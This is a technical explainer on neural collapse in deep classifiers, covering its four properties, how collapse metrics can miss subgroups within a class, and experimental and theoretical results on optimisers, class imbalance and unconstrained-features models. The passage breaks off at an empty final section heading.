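# Neural collapse in deep classifiers, and what happens to subgroups inside a class

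## Features, class means and the simplex

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears inside neural-network classifiers late in training. These classifiers turn each input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers and use the list to choose a label. If training continues well after the network labels every training example correctly, the lists for all examples of one class converge towards a single point, and the points for the different classes spread out until every pair is equally far apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, after finding it across a range of standard image classifiers.

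A class can contain distinct subgroups, though. The class "cow" might hold cows on grass and a few cows on sand. Under full collapse, every training cow lands on one point, so the network's final representation no longer distinguishes the two groups. Classifiers tend to fail on such minority subgroups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) gives cows on sand and camels on grass as examples of where a model with high average accuracy goes wrong. Trained networks only approach full collapse, so other outcomes are possible, and we need some definitions to tell them apart.

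### From input to label

All the layers of a deep classifier except the last compute a function h that maps an input x to a vector h(x) of p numbers, called the feature or last-layer embedding of x. The last layer is linear. It has a weight vector w_c and a number b_c for each of the C classes, and it gives class c the score ⟨w_c, h(x)⟩ + b_c. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The weight vectors form the rows of a matrix W.

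Training adjusts all the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For one example with correct class y and scores z_1, …, z_C, that loss is

loss = −log( exp(z_y) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)) ).

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss approaches zero as this probability approaches 1, but never reaches zero because that would take infinite scores. Most training recipes add weight decay, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, which stops the weights from growing without limit. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that in runs of practical length, the measures of collapse fell only with weight decay.

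At some epoch (one pass through the training data), the training error reaches about zero, but the loss can still fall. In a two-class problem, an example whose correct class leads by 5 points of score has a loss of 0.0067, and a lead of 10 points reduces it to 0.00005. Optimisation therefore keeps changing the network. Papyan and colleagues call this stretch the terminal phase of training, and the four properties of neural collapse describe the arrangement that the features and the last layer approach during it. Very roughly, they approach it because wide, even spacing between classes gives the lowest loss for a given size of weights.

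### The four properties

Take a training set with equally many examples in each class. The class mean μ_c is the average feature of the examples with label c, and the global mean μ_G is the average of the class means. Two matrices describe the spread:

Σ_W = average over all examples of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over all classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

Σ_W is the within-class covariance, the scatter of features around their own class mean. Σ_B is the between-class covariance, the scatter of the class means around the global mean. They add up to the total covariance of the features. The trace (tr) of each matrix is a mean squared distance. For example, tr Σ_W is the average squared distance from an example to its class mean.

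NC1, variability collapse, is the statement that Σ_W → 0 as training proceeds while the class means stay apart. To track it, Papyan and colleagues used the NC1 statistic

(1/C) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

in which † marks the pseudo-inverse, a version of the matrix inverse that also exists for matrices with no ordinary inverse. A value of 0 is usually read as full collapse. (That reading turns out to be too generous.)

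NC2 concerns the class means after subtraction of the global mean. Their lengths ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ become equal, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them tends to −1/(C−1). Vectors with these properties form a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. In its standard position the frame consists of the columns of

M = √(C/(C−1)) · (I − (1/C) 1 1ᵀ),

where I is the C × C identity matrix and 1 is a column of C ones. Rotating the frame or rescaling it leaves it a simplex ETF.

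The simplex makes the smallest angle between any two of C vectors as large as possible. If C unit vectors all have the same pairwise cosine q, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C−1)q. This cannot be negative, so q is at least −1/(C−1), which is its value in the simplex. If the cosines differ, the same calculation shows that their average is at least −1/(C−1), so the cosine of the closest pair is too.

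With three classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/2, and the means point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. Four classes give −1/3 and a regular tetrahedron, with angles of about 109.5 degrees. Ten classes give −1/9, or 96.4 degrees, and with a thousand classes the means are nearly perpendicular. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) explains that the frame for C classes lies in C−1 dimensions. This is why *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) requires the number of classes to be at most the feature dimension plus one. Image classifiers are usually well below this limit.

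NC3, self-duality, relates the last layer's weight matrix W to the features. Let Ṁ be the matrix whose columns are the centred class means. Then Wᵀ/‖W‖ and Ṁ/‖Ṁ‖ converge to each other, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each class's weight vector ends up pointing in the same direction as its centred class mean.

NC4 says that the network's decision comes to match a very simple rule, which picks the class whose mean is nearest:

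argmax_c (⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c) = argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖.

The review *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) gives a metric for each property. The metric for NC4 is the fraction of examples on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagree.

The four properties are not independent. Papyan and colleagues proved that exact NC1 and NC2 bring NC3 and NC4 with them, provided the last layer is the best one for the given features (the least-squares solution, or the widest-margin classifier that gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches). The step from NC3 to NC4 is short. Once the weights align with the means, the score of class c rises and falls with ⟨μ_c − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩. The squared distance to the class mean expands as

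‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2⟨μ_c − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩ + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖².

The term ‖h − μ_G‖² does not depend on the class, and neither does ‖μ_c − μ_G‖² under NC2. The class whose mean is nearest to h therefore gets the highest score.

In practice, the measures of collapse don't reach zero. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022) point out in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* that in every empirical paper they level off above it, at a value that varies with the dataset, the architecture and the training settings. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold below which a network counts as collapsed, so Zhao and colleagues compare each value with its starting level and with the lowest value they saw in any run. They also found runs in which NC1 and NC2 were low but NC3 failed. NC4 held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, regardless of the other measures, so NC4 alone is weak evidence of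 collapse.

### Subgroups inside a class

A subgroup is any identifiable part of a class. It may be a subclass, which is a finer category hidden under one label, as when "dog" and "airplane" are merged into one label. It may be a domain, such as the sketches in a class that also contains photographs. It may also be defined by a spurious attribute, which is one that correlates with the label without determining it, such as the background in pictures of cows. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) writes this last kind of group as a pair g = (a, y) of a spurious attribute a and a label y, and defines worst-group accuracy as the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Average accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group. If a model gets 98% right on a group that makes up 95% of the data and 60% right on the remaining 5%, its average is still 96.1%.

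Within-class covariance splits along subgroup lines, in the same way that total covariance splits along class lines. Let subgroup g make up a share s_g of class c, with mean μ_cg and covariance Σ_cg. For any example in it,

h − μ_c = (h − μ_cg) + (μ_cg − μ_c).

Multiply this vector by its own transpose and average over the subgroup. The cross terms drop out, because h − μ_cg averages to zero there. What remains is

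Σ_W = Σ_sub + Σ_in

Σ_sub = average over classes of the sum over g of s_g (μ_cg − μ_c)(μ_cg − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_in = average over classes of the sum over g of s_g Σ_cg

The between-subgroup part Σ_sub measures how far the subgroup means lie from their class mean, and the within-subgroup part Σ_in measures the scatter inside each subgroup.

Exact NC1 means Σ_W = 0, so tr Σ_sub + tr Σ_in = 0. Neither trace can be negative, so both are zero. Since tr Σ_sub is a weighted average of the squared distances ‖μ_cg − μ_c‖², every one of those distances must also be zero. All subgroup means of a class therefore coincide with the class mean, and so with each other. This holds for any choice of subgroups, including backgrounds, hospitals and drawing styles.

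Near-collapse constrains subgroups much less, and rare ones least. A subgroup with share s satisfies ‖μ_cg − μ_c‖² ≤ C · tr Σ_W / s. With two classes and a subgroup that makes up one hundredth of its class, the distance between the subgroup mean and the class mean can be about 14 times the typical spread √(tr Σ_W). The class mean is also closer to the majority's mean. If 95% of cows stand on grass and the rest on sand, it lies one twentieth of the way from the grass mean to the sand mean. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) starts from a similar hypothesis, that features collapse to class means dominated by majority data. It also notes that earlier findings are mixed, with one group of researchers linking collapse to less biased representations and another to groups that are harder to separate, and it calls the role of collapse in worst-group performance unclear.

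"Subgroup collapse" has two nearly opposite meanings. Either the subgroups of a class merge, so that Σ_sub goes to zero, or each subgroup tightens into a separate cluster, so that Σ_in goes to zero while Σ_sub does not. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) distinguish the two in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* with a table of average squared distances between the examples of every pair of subclasses. If subclasses merge, the distance between two of them under the same label is as small as the distance inside either one. If each subclass collapses to its own mean, only the distances inside a subclass are small. Exact neural collapse predicts merging, whereas we would expect tight separate clusters if the structure of the inputs, rather than the label, determined where features go.

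In an intermediate case that matters a good deal in practice, the distance between subgroups is very small compared with the distance between classes but large compared with the scatter within each subgroup.

### Two classes, four clusters

Suppose the features have two coordinates, horizontal and vertical. Two classes have means at (10, 0) and (−10, 0). Each class has two subgroups of equal size, one centred 1 unit above the class mean and the other 1 unit below. Examples vary randomly around their subgroup's centre, with standard deviation 0.1 on each axis.

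On the horizontal axis the within-class variance is just the noise, 0.1² = 0.01. On the vertical axis it is 0.01 plus the subgroup offset squared, which makes 1.01. The class means differ only horizontally, with variance 100. So

Σ_W = diag(0.01, 1.01), Σ_B = diag(100, 0), Σ_B† = diag(0.01, 0).

The NC1 statistic is ½ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005, which researchers would report as strong collapse. Yet the two subgroups of each class lie 2 units apart, or 20 times the standard deviation of the noise. A linear probe (a linear classifier trained on the frozen features) could tell them apart almost without error.

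The pseudo-inverse produces this result. It inverts the variances that are above zero and leaves the zeros as they are, so any spread along a direction in which the class means do not differ gets multiplied by zero. Without any subgroups the statistic would have exactly the same value. Some variations on the example, with the class means held in place:

| Subgroup offset from class mean | Noise (standard deviation) | NC1 statistic | tr Σ_W / tr Σ_B | Distance between subgroups, in standard deviations |
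| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| ±1 vertical | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.0102 | 20 |
| ±10 vertical | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 1.0002 | 200 |
| ±1 horizontal | 0.1 | 0.00505 | 0.0102 | 20 |
| ±0.1 vertical | 0.01 | 0.0000005 | 0.0001 | 20 |

With a vertical offset of ±10, the four clusters lie at the corners of a square, so each subgroup is as far from the other subgroup in its class as from its counterpart in the other class. The NC1 statistic is unchanged, but a horizontal offset of ±1 increases it a hundredfold.

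Papyan and colleagues read the statistic as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, a standard quantity in multivariate statistics that helps predict misclassification. Weighting directions this way makes sense for that purpose, because the vertical scatter in the example does not make misclassification more likely. However, a low value does not mean that each class has become a point.

The gap also appears outside toy examples. A ResNet50, a widely used image network, produces features with 2,048 coordinates, but the means of 1,000 classes can differ along at most 999 directions, so the statistic leaves out more than half of the feature space. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, trained this network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured within-class variation separately in the directions where class means differ and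 in the remaining directions. Variation fell steadily in the class-mean directions but kept rising in the others. If the features grew longer overall, that might account for some of the rise, but not for the two quantities moving in opposite directions.

Xu and Liu also proved that the loss allows this if it doesn't penalise the features. When p exceeds C, there is a direction u orthogonal to every weight vector w_c. Adding a large multiple of u to one training example's feature and subtracting the same multiple from another's in the same class can make Σ_W arbitrarily large without changing the scores, the class means or the loss. Theories in which full collapse is the only optimum avoid this by penalising the size of the features directly.

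They also raise a numerical objection. In their ImageNet run the 999th eigenvalue of Σ_B was about 0.002, and inverting it multiplies any variation along that direction by 500. Their replacement, the Variability Collapse Index, is 1 − tr(Σ_T† Σ_B)/rank(Σ_B), where Σ_T is the total covariance. It is more stable, but it doesn't help detect subgroups, because in the two-class example it is about 0.0001 whether or not they exist.

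Tirer and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, tr Σ_W / tr Σ_B, arguing that it is easier to analyse and that the trace of a covariance matrix is zero only if the whole matrix is zero. It counts scatter in every direction equally. In the two-class example, the offset between subgroups raises it from 0.0002 to 1.02/100, or about 0.01.

Papers use the name NC1 for both quantities. Kothapalli and Tirer (2024), in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, use the plain ratio and list several papers that do the same. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) also uses the plain ratio, while Zhao and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse. Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, distinguishes the two and adds that a ratio of scatters is not enough on its own to verify the angles between class means, the alignment of the classifier or the nearest-mean rule. Values from papers that use different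 definitions are not comparable, and only a plain ratio of exactly zero guarantees that subgroups have merged.

Subgroups can remain well separated even when the plain ratio is small. In the last row of the table, the offset and the noise are both a tenth of their original size. The plain ratio has dropped to 0.0001, but the subgroups are still 20 standard deviations apart. The ratio of tr Σ_sub to tr Σ_in is 50 both here and in the original example. Computing it requires subgroup labels, or at least a good guess at them from clustering. The distance table of Yang and colleagues gives the same information. For the original example, the average squared distance is 0.04 between two examples of the same subgroup, 4.04 between the two subgroups of a class, and at least 400.04 between classes. The first two distances are both tiny compared with the third, but the second is about 100 times the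 first.

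## The 480 image classifiers of 2020 and later tests

Papyan and colleagues based their claim on 480 trained networks. They used seven standard image datasets: MNIST and SVHN (digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (small photographs of animals and objects), and ImageNet. They removed images from MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet so that every class in a dataset had the same number, for example 5,000 per digit in MNIST and 600 per class in ImageNet. On each dataset they trained three families of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and adapted the depth to the difficulty of the data.

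The 480 classifiers come from a search over learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Training three network architectures on six datasets with 25 learning rates produced 450 models, and training three on ImageNet with 10 learning rates produced another 30. For each pair of dataset and architecture, the researchers kept the model with the lowest test error in the last epoch, so their published curves describe 21 models.

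All the networks were trained to minimize cross-entropy loss with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. Training lasted 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. Weight decay was 0.0001 on ImageNet and 0.0005 elsewhere. Papyan and colleagues used no data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the images), so each network trained on exactly the same images in every epoch. Because some of the datasets contain wrong labels that a network may never fit, they counted the terminal phase as starting at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet, instead of 100%.

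They tracked six quantities, all of which are zero at full collapse:

| Property | Quantity |
| --- | --- |
| NC1 | the NC1 statistic |
| NC2, equal lengths | standard deviation of the lengths of the centred class means, divided by their average |
| NC2, equal angles | standard deviation of the cosines between pairs of class means |
| NC2, widest angles | average gap between those cosines and −1/(C−1) |
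| NC3 | squared distance between Wᵀ and Ṁ, each scaled to length 1 |
| NC4 | share of test images on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagree |

They also computed the three NC2 quantities for the last layer's weight vectors. Everything except NC4 used the training images (test images collapse much less). The measures fell during training and kept falling well after the training error reached about zero.

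The ImageNet networks changed in the same direction as those trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but their results are plotted as curves without listed final values, so it is hard to tell how far they remained from full collapse. Other evidence suggests that ImageNet is the weakest case. Two of the three ImageNet networks lost test accuracy late in training, and in Xu and Liu's later ImageNet run, the scatter outside the class-mean directions grew.

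### Accuracy and robustness

Papyan and colleagues reported two main benefits of training past zero error, one of which was higher test accuracy. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 networks between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, with a median gain across all 21 of 0.35 percentage points. It fell for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet, where DenseNet lost 2.7 points. The comparison is biased towards the last epoch, because the researchers had chosen each network for its test error at that point.

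The other benefit was resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. For each network, the researchers took 100 test images and searched for the smallest change that would flip the predicted label. Relative to the size of the image, this change grew by a median of 0.025 as training continued past zero error. The mean increase was 0.245, so a few networks account for most of the average gain.

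Later results on similar networks suggest that these were still easy to fool. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained a VGG and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 until the features collapsed. They then changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, in the direction that raised the loss. The networks misclassified essentially all of the altered images, whose features had moved from the correct class mean to near a wrong one. Random noise of the same size hardly moved the features.

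Su and colleagues also examined adversarial training, in which the network trains on freshly altered images instead of the originals. After 400 epochs, the network classified both the original and the altered training images perfectly, and both sets had collapsed to the same simplex. The altered images were somewhat more scattered around its corners than the originals.

A second method, TRADES, gave a different result. Its loss is the sum of the cross-entropy on the original image and a penalty on any difference between the network's predictions for the original and altered images. Training drove both terms towards zero, but the collapse measures stayed about ten times higher than under adversarial training, and the class means did not approach a simplex. A network can therefore be robust and fit its training data almost perfectly without collapsing. The cause is unclear. The penalty may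 be responsible, because it compares the two predictions with each other without using the label, and so gives no direct incentive for tighter classes.

### Squared error

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the scores move further apart. Squared error has fixed targets, usually 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the scores can stop changing once they reach them.

*Neural Collapse Dynamics* compares cross-entropy and squared error on MNIST, using a network with five hidden layers. With cross-entropy alone, training accuracy passed 99% by epoch 20, but the plain ratio tr Σ_W / tr Σ_B never dropped below 0.076 in 600 epochs. In runs that switched to squared error after 200 epochs, the ratio fell below 0.01 around epoch 300. The average length of a feature shrank from about 27 early in training to about 1.

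The cross-entropy result comes from a single run with one optimiser, so it is at most evidence that collapse is slow. The paper credits its two-stage procedure partly to Papyan and colleagues, but they used cross-entropy throughout. Switching to squared error does not reliably speed up collapse. On CIFAR-100, the switch destabilised the network under all three optimiser settings tested, and none produced a valid collapse.

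### Optimisers

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest test of training methods, with 3,888 planned runs combining two architectures, three small image datasets, six optimisers and 108 settings of learning rate, momentum and weight decay. Their most notable result concerns Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient. Weight decay can be applied in Adam in two ways. Coupled decay adds λW to the gradient before the rescaling, whereas decoupled decay, used in AdamW, shrinks the weights in a separate step.

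The difference shows up in the sum of the class weight vectors, s = w_1 + … + w_C. The corners of a centred simplex add up to zero, so s must vanish if the last layer is to match one. For a single example, the cross-entropy gradient for w_c is

(p_c − y_c) h,

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The p_c add up to 1 and so do the y_c, so the gradients for all the classes add up to zero. Under SGD without momentum, only weight decay can change s. With learning rate η,

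s_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ) s_t.

The sum shrinks exponentially if λ is positive and stays at its initial value if λ is zero, which partly explains why weight decay matters so much for collapse.

Adam's rescaling breaks the cancellation. In an extreme version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, the correct class takes a step in one direction and the C−1 other classes take equal steps in the opposite direction, which leaves C−2 steps uncancelled. Zhao and colleagues analysed this version with the features fixed at a simplex. Under decoupled decay, their measure of the squared length of s tends to (C−2)²/λ², which is zero only when there are two classes. Under coupled decay, the λW term eventually grows large enough to reverse some of the signs, and s can return to zero if the learning rate shrinks suitably.

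The experiments agree. For each optimiser, these are the values from the run with the lowest NC3 among those that passed 99% training accuracy:

| Optimiser | Measure of s | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD, coupled decay | 0.000015 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SGD, decoupled decay | 0.00015 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Adam | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

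With AdamW, NC3 fails even though NC1 and NC2 are as low as with any other optimiser. NC1 is what matters for subgroups, so AdamW does not guarantee that they stay apart. However, it may slow their merging, because in a comparison that followed the 2020 recipe, NC1 ended at 0.20 with AdamW, compared with 0.04 with Adam and 0.05 with SGD.

Zhao and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of decay in different proportions while holding the total fixed. A larger share of coupled decay brought the network closer to collapse, but validation accuracy barely changed. This weakens the case that collapse caused the accuracy gains seen in 2020.

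### Classes of unequal size

The experiments so far used the same number of examples in every class. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, tested what happens when some classes are rare. They cut three, five or seven of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST to 1/R of their full size and trained VGG and ResNet18 networks on the result. As R increased, the angles between the weight vectors of the rare classes shrank, and at large enough R the vectors were identical.

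Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. A network in this state gives every rare class the same probability for any input, so it cannot tell rare classes apart even on its training images. Roughly, the rare classes contribute so little to the average loss that giving each one its own weight vector would add more to the weight-decay penalty than it would take off the loss. Adding data to the common classes can even make accuracy on the rare ones worse. When the researchers kept five or six images in each rare class and added images to the common ones, test accuracy on the rare classes had fallen by the time R reached 1,000. Their theorem covers only the limit as R goes to infinity. The evidence for a finite threshold is numerical and experimental, although the predicted and observed thresholds agree closely.

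Minority collapse implies training errors, so it lies outside the terminal phase. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) derives the geometry for a network that fits every label. It uses the unconstrained features model, a simplified theory that treats each example's feature as a free variable, and lets the penalty on weights and features shrink towards zero. Up to a common scale, the best scores are then 1 − 1/C for the correct class and −1/C for each of the others, however unequal the class sizes are.

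The features and weights that produce these scores do change. Put the scores in a matrix Z with one column per training example, and take its singular value decomposition Z = VΛUᵀ. The inner products between weight vectors are the entries of VΛVᵀ, and those between features are the entries of UΛUᵀ. A common class fills many columns of Z and so has more influence on the decomposition. For ten classes, five of them rare, the result works out as follows:

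| R | Angle between weight vectors of two rare classes | Same, two common classes | Angle between features of two rare classes | Length of common-class weight vectors relative to rare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96.4° | 96.4° | 96.4° | 1.0 |
| 10 | 88.1° | 98.3° | 100.8° | 1.6 |
| 100 | 70.2° | 98.5° | 103.2° | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 47.9° | 98.5° | 104.1° | 3.0 |

The weight vectors of rare classes slowly move closer together, while their features move slightly further apart. With only two classes, the geometry stays a regular simplex at any R. Thrampoulidis and colleagues found that ResNet-18 networks trained on classes of unequal size came closer to the predicted geometry than to the regular simplex, but the match got worse as the imbalance increased.

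The two accounts differ mainly in the regularisation they assume. Minority collapse requires a penalty that is strong relative to the rare classes' contribution to the loss, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues showed that it does not occur when the penalty is small and R is finite. Both accounts predict that NC1 still holds, so all examples of a class share one feature.

### Rare classes and rare subgroups

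It would be easy to think of a rare subgroup as a small version of a rare class, but the theory treats them very differently. Fix the last layer's weights W in the unconstrained features model. The best feature h for a training example with label y then minimises

loss(Wh, y) + (λ/2)‖h‖².

This expression depends on the example only through its label, and it has a single minimum because the penalty makes it strongly convex. A cow on sand therefore has the same best feature as a cow on grass, whether sand appears in half of the cow pictures or in one out of a thousand. Thrampoulidis and colleagues use essentially this argument to show that NC1 holds for classes of any size. The best W depends on the class sizes but not on the mix of subgroups inside each class.

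The network makes training errors if two rare classes merge, but not if two subgroups of the same class merge. Nothing in the loss keeps those subgroups apart.

This argument applies to the end of training in a model without inputs. In a real network, the same layers compute every feature from the image, and the features of a cow on sand may be harder to move to the common point than those of a cow on grass. A rare subgroup also contributes less to each training step, so its features could still be far from that point when training stops.

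### Where collapse is reliable

Strong collapse is a safe expectation only when a network trains on a balanced dataset with about ten classes, fits every training label, and keeps training long afterwards, with moderate weight decay and an objective such as ordinary cross-entropy, squared error or standard adversarial training. If the optimiser is adaptive, the weight decay should also be coupled for all four properties to appear together, as the 2026 comparison of Adam and AdamW shows.

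Weight decay can be set too high. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, the plain ratio fell below 0.01 in all nine MNIST runs with weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.0001, but in none of the three runs at 0.0005. Papyan and colleagues had used 0.0005 successfully with SGD and cross-entropy, whereas these runs used Adam and switched to squared error, so a value that works in one training setup may be too high in another.

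The training time needed depends on the network and the data. In the same study, a small ResNet needed 110 epochs on MNIST and up to 660 on CIFAR-10. Widening the five-layer network from 128 to 1,024 units per layer cut the time from 383 epochs to 257. Seven hidden layers took 340 epochs, compared with 297 for five. The study also reports that three layers were fastest, but it used a looser cut-off of 0.05 for shallow networks, so the comparison is not fair.

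The activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, affects how far collapse goes. Networks with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, got below 0.01. Those with the smoother functions tanh and GELU levelled off above 0.01, and those with SiLU did not cleanly get below even 0.05. A small vision transformer, a different type of image network, levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021.

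More classes make full collapse harder to reach. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, argue that standard training rarely attains it. Their main evidence is the effective rank of the class means, which is roughly the number of directions over which the means spread evenly. A simplex has an effective rank of C−1. With cross-entropy training, the class means reached 8.6 out of 9 on CIFAR-10 but only 57.1 out of 99 on CIFAR-100. The paper also reports high effective ranks for the scatter within classes, but this is weaker evidence because effective rank ignores the size of the scatter, so a class whose features all lie within a millionth of their mean can still have a high one. The paper proposes alternative losses that scale every feature and weight vector to length 1, and with these the class means reached 99.0 on CIFAR-100. Language models, which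 predict the next word from tens of thousands of possibilities, are much further from the ten-class setting.

The 2026 evidence on class balance is indirect, since it concerns accuracy. Koromilas and colleagues trained on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with classes of very unequal size. At the most extreme imbalance, an existing method that fixes the last layer as a simplex from the start raised accuracy from 70.2% to 71.3% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 37.4% to 36.2% on CIFAR-100. Imposing the balanced geometry therefore does not reliably undo the effects of imbalance.

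There is even less evidence on augmentation. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* leaves it out, saying that it increases variation within classes and suppresses NC1, but does not test this. Many practical training recipes use augmentation, and people often fine-tune existing models for far fewer epochs than these experiments ran, so the collapse measures need checking in each case.

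## Why the training loss favours a simplex

Most explanations of neural collapse leave out nearly all of the network. A large network can fit almost any labelling of its training images, so theorists assume that its early layers can also put each training example's feature anywhere. This assumption underlies the unconstrained features model, already familiar from the theory of rare classes, which optimises the features directly together with the last layer. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analysed a version that stays close to ordinary training. With C classes of n examples each, and N = Cn examples in total, they minimise

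f = (1/N) Σ_i loss(W h_i + b, y_i) + (λ_W/2) Σ_c ‖w_c‖² + (λ_H/2) Σ_i ‖h_i‖² + (λ_b/2) ‖b‖².

The first term is the average cross-entropy loss, and the others penalise the last layer's weights, the features and the last layer's biases. Real training penalises the weights of every layer instead of the features. Zhu and colleagues argue that this also limits the length of the feature vectors, because small weights acting on bounded inputs cannot produce long ones.

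### Why the examples of a class merge

Hold W and b fixed and look at one class c. As a function of the scores z, the cross-entropy loss is log(Σ_j exp(z_j)) − z_c, which is convex. The scores depend linearly on the feature, apart from the constant b, so the loss is convex in h as well. Its average over the class is therefore at least its value at the class mean:

(1/n) Σ_i loss(W h_i + b, c) ≥ loss(W μ_c + b, c).

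The squared lengths of the features split into two parts:

(1/n) Σ_i ‖h_i‖² = ‖μ_c‖² + (1/n) Σ_i ‖h_i − μ_c‖².

Replacing every feature with its class mean cannot raise the loss, and it lowers the feature penalty by exactly (λ_H/2) N tr Σ_W. Any arrangement with scatter inside a class can therefore be improved, so Σ_W = 0 at the minimum. Kothapalli credits an earlier form of this averaging step, for network outputs instead of features, to Wojtowytsch and E.

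The saving depends on tr Σ_W = tr Σ_sub + tr Σ_in, so an offset between subgroups is penalised as much as random scatter of the same size. The model therefore predicts that all subgroups, common or rare, merge completely. It could hardly predict otherwise, because f includes neither the inputs nor anything that marks an example's subgroup.

### Why the class means spread out evenly

Once the features of each class have merged into a single point, only C class means and C weight vectors remain. Ignoring the biases, we define m as the correct class's score minus another class's score, averaged over all pairs of classes. Three inequalities then give the simplex.

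Because the exponential function is convex, uneven leads give a higher loss than even leads with the same average. The average loss is at least log(1 + (C−1)e^{−m}), where C is the number of classes and m is the average lead, with equality only if every class leads every other by the same amount.

The average lead is also limited by the sizes of the weights and means. Write w̄ for the average weight vector and M for the matrix of class means. Then

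(C−1) m = Σ_c ⟨w_c − w̄, μ_c⟩ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖M‖.

Equality holds only if the weight vectors sum to zero and each class mean is the same multiple of its class's weight vector (NC3).

Finally, the two penalties add up to at least κ‖W‖‖M‖, where κ = √(nλ_Wλ_H). Putting these together,

f ≥ log(1 + (C−1)e^{−m}) + (C−1)κm.

Only a simplex reaches this bound. If the leads are equal and each mean is a multiple of its weight vector, then w_c has the same inner product with each of the other C−1 weight vectors. Since the weight vectors sum to zero, these products sum to −‖w_c‖², so each is −‖w_c‖²/(C−1). The same argument applied to w_j gives ⟨w_c, w_j⟩ = −‖w_j‖²/(C−1), so all the weight vectors have the same length and the cosine between any two is −1/(C−1).

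The bound also gives the size of the simplex. The bound is lowest at m = log(1/κ − C + 1), provided κ is below 1/C. With stronger penalties, the best solution sets all weights and features to zero. For ten classes of 5,000 images, with λ_W = 0.01 and λ_H = 0.00001 as in one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the best lead is 3.6 and the probability of the correct class is 0.80. Making both penalties 100 times weaker raises these to 8.4 and 0.998.

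### Whether training can find it

Because f contains the product of W and the features, it is not convex in both together. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless proved that if the feature dimension exceeds the number of classes and the classes are balanced, every local minimum of f is a global one. At every other point with zero gradient, f curves downwards in at least one direction. Gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes such points, so it should not get stuck at a poor solution.

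The proof replaces the product of the weights W and the features H with a single matrix Z. The smallest value of ½(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) over all factorizations Z = WH is the sum of Z's singular values, which is convex in Z. Zhu and colleagues compare the original problem with this convex one and find the downward directions in the part of feature space orthogonal to every weight vector, so they need a spare dimension.

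They also trained ResNet18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with SGD, Adam and L-BFGS (a method that also estimates curvature). All three optimizers produced collapse, although test accuracy differed noticeably. NC3 fails under AdamW, but this does not contradict the theorem, because decoupled weight decay does not follow the gradient of f.

To check whether the inputs matter, Zhu and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, then trained ResNet18s and four-layer fully connected networks of different widths on the relabelled data. The wide networks memorised the labels and collapsed, and both training error and the collapse measures improved with width. Each random class contained images from all ten original categories, so the images in a class evidently don't need to look alike for collapse to occur.

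The experiment is good evidence that large networks can move features almost freely, but weaker evidence about subgroups. Zhu and colleagues measured NC1 with the pseudo-inverse, which misses offsets in directions where the class means do not differ. Random labels also remove any benefit from treating cats alike, because the cats carry ten different labels. When a category shares one label, as in CIFAR-10 with ten classes merged into five, a network can handle the category as a unit and may benefit less from splitting it up.

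### How weak the pull is

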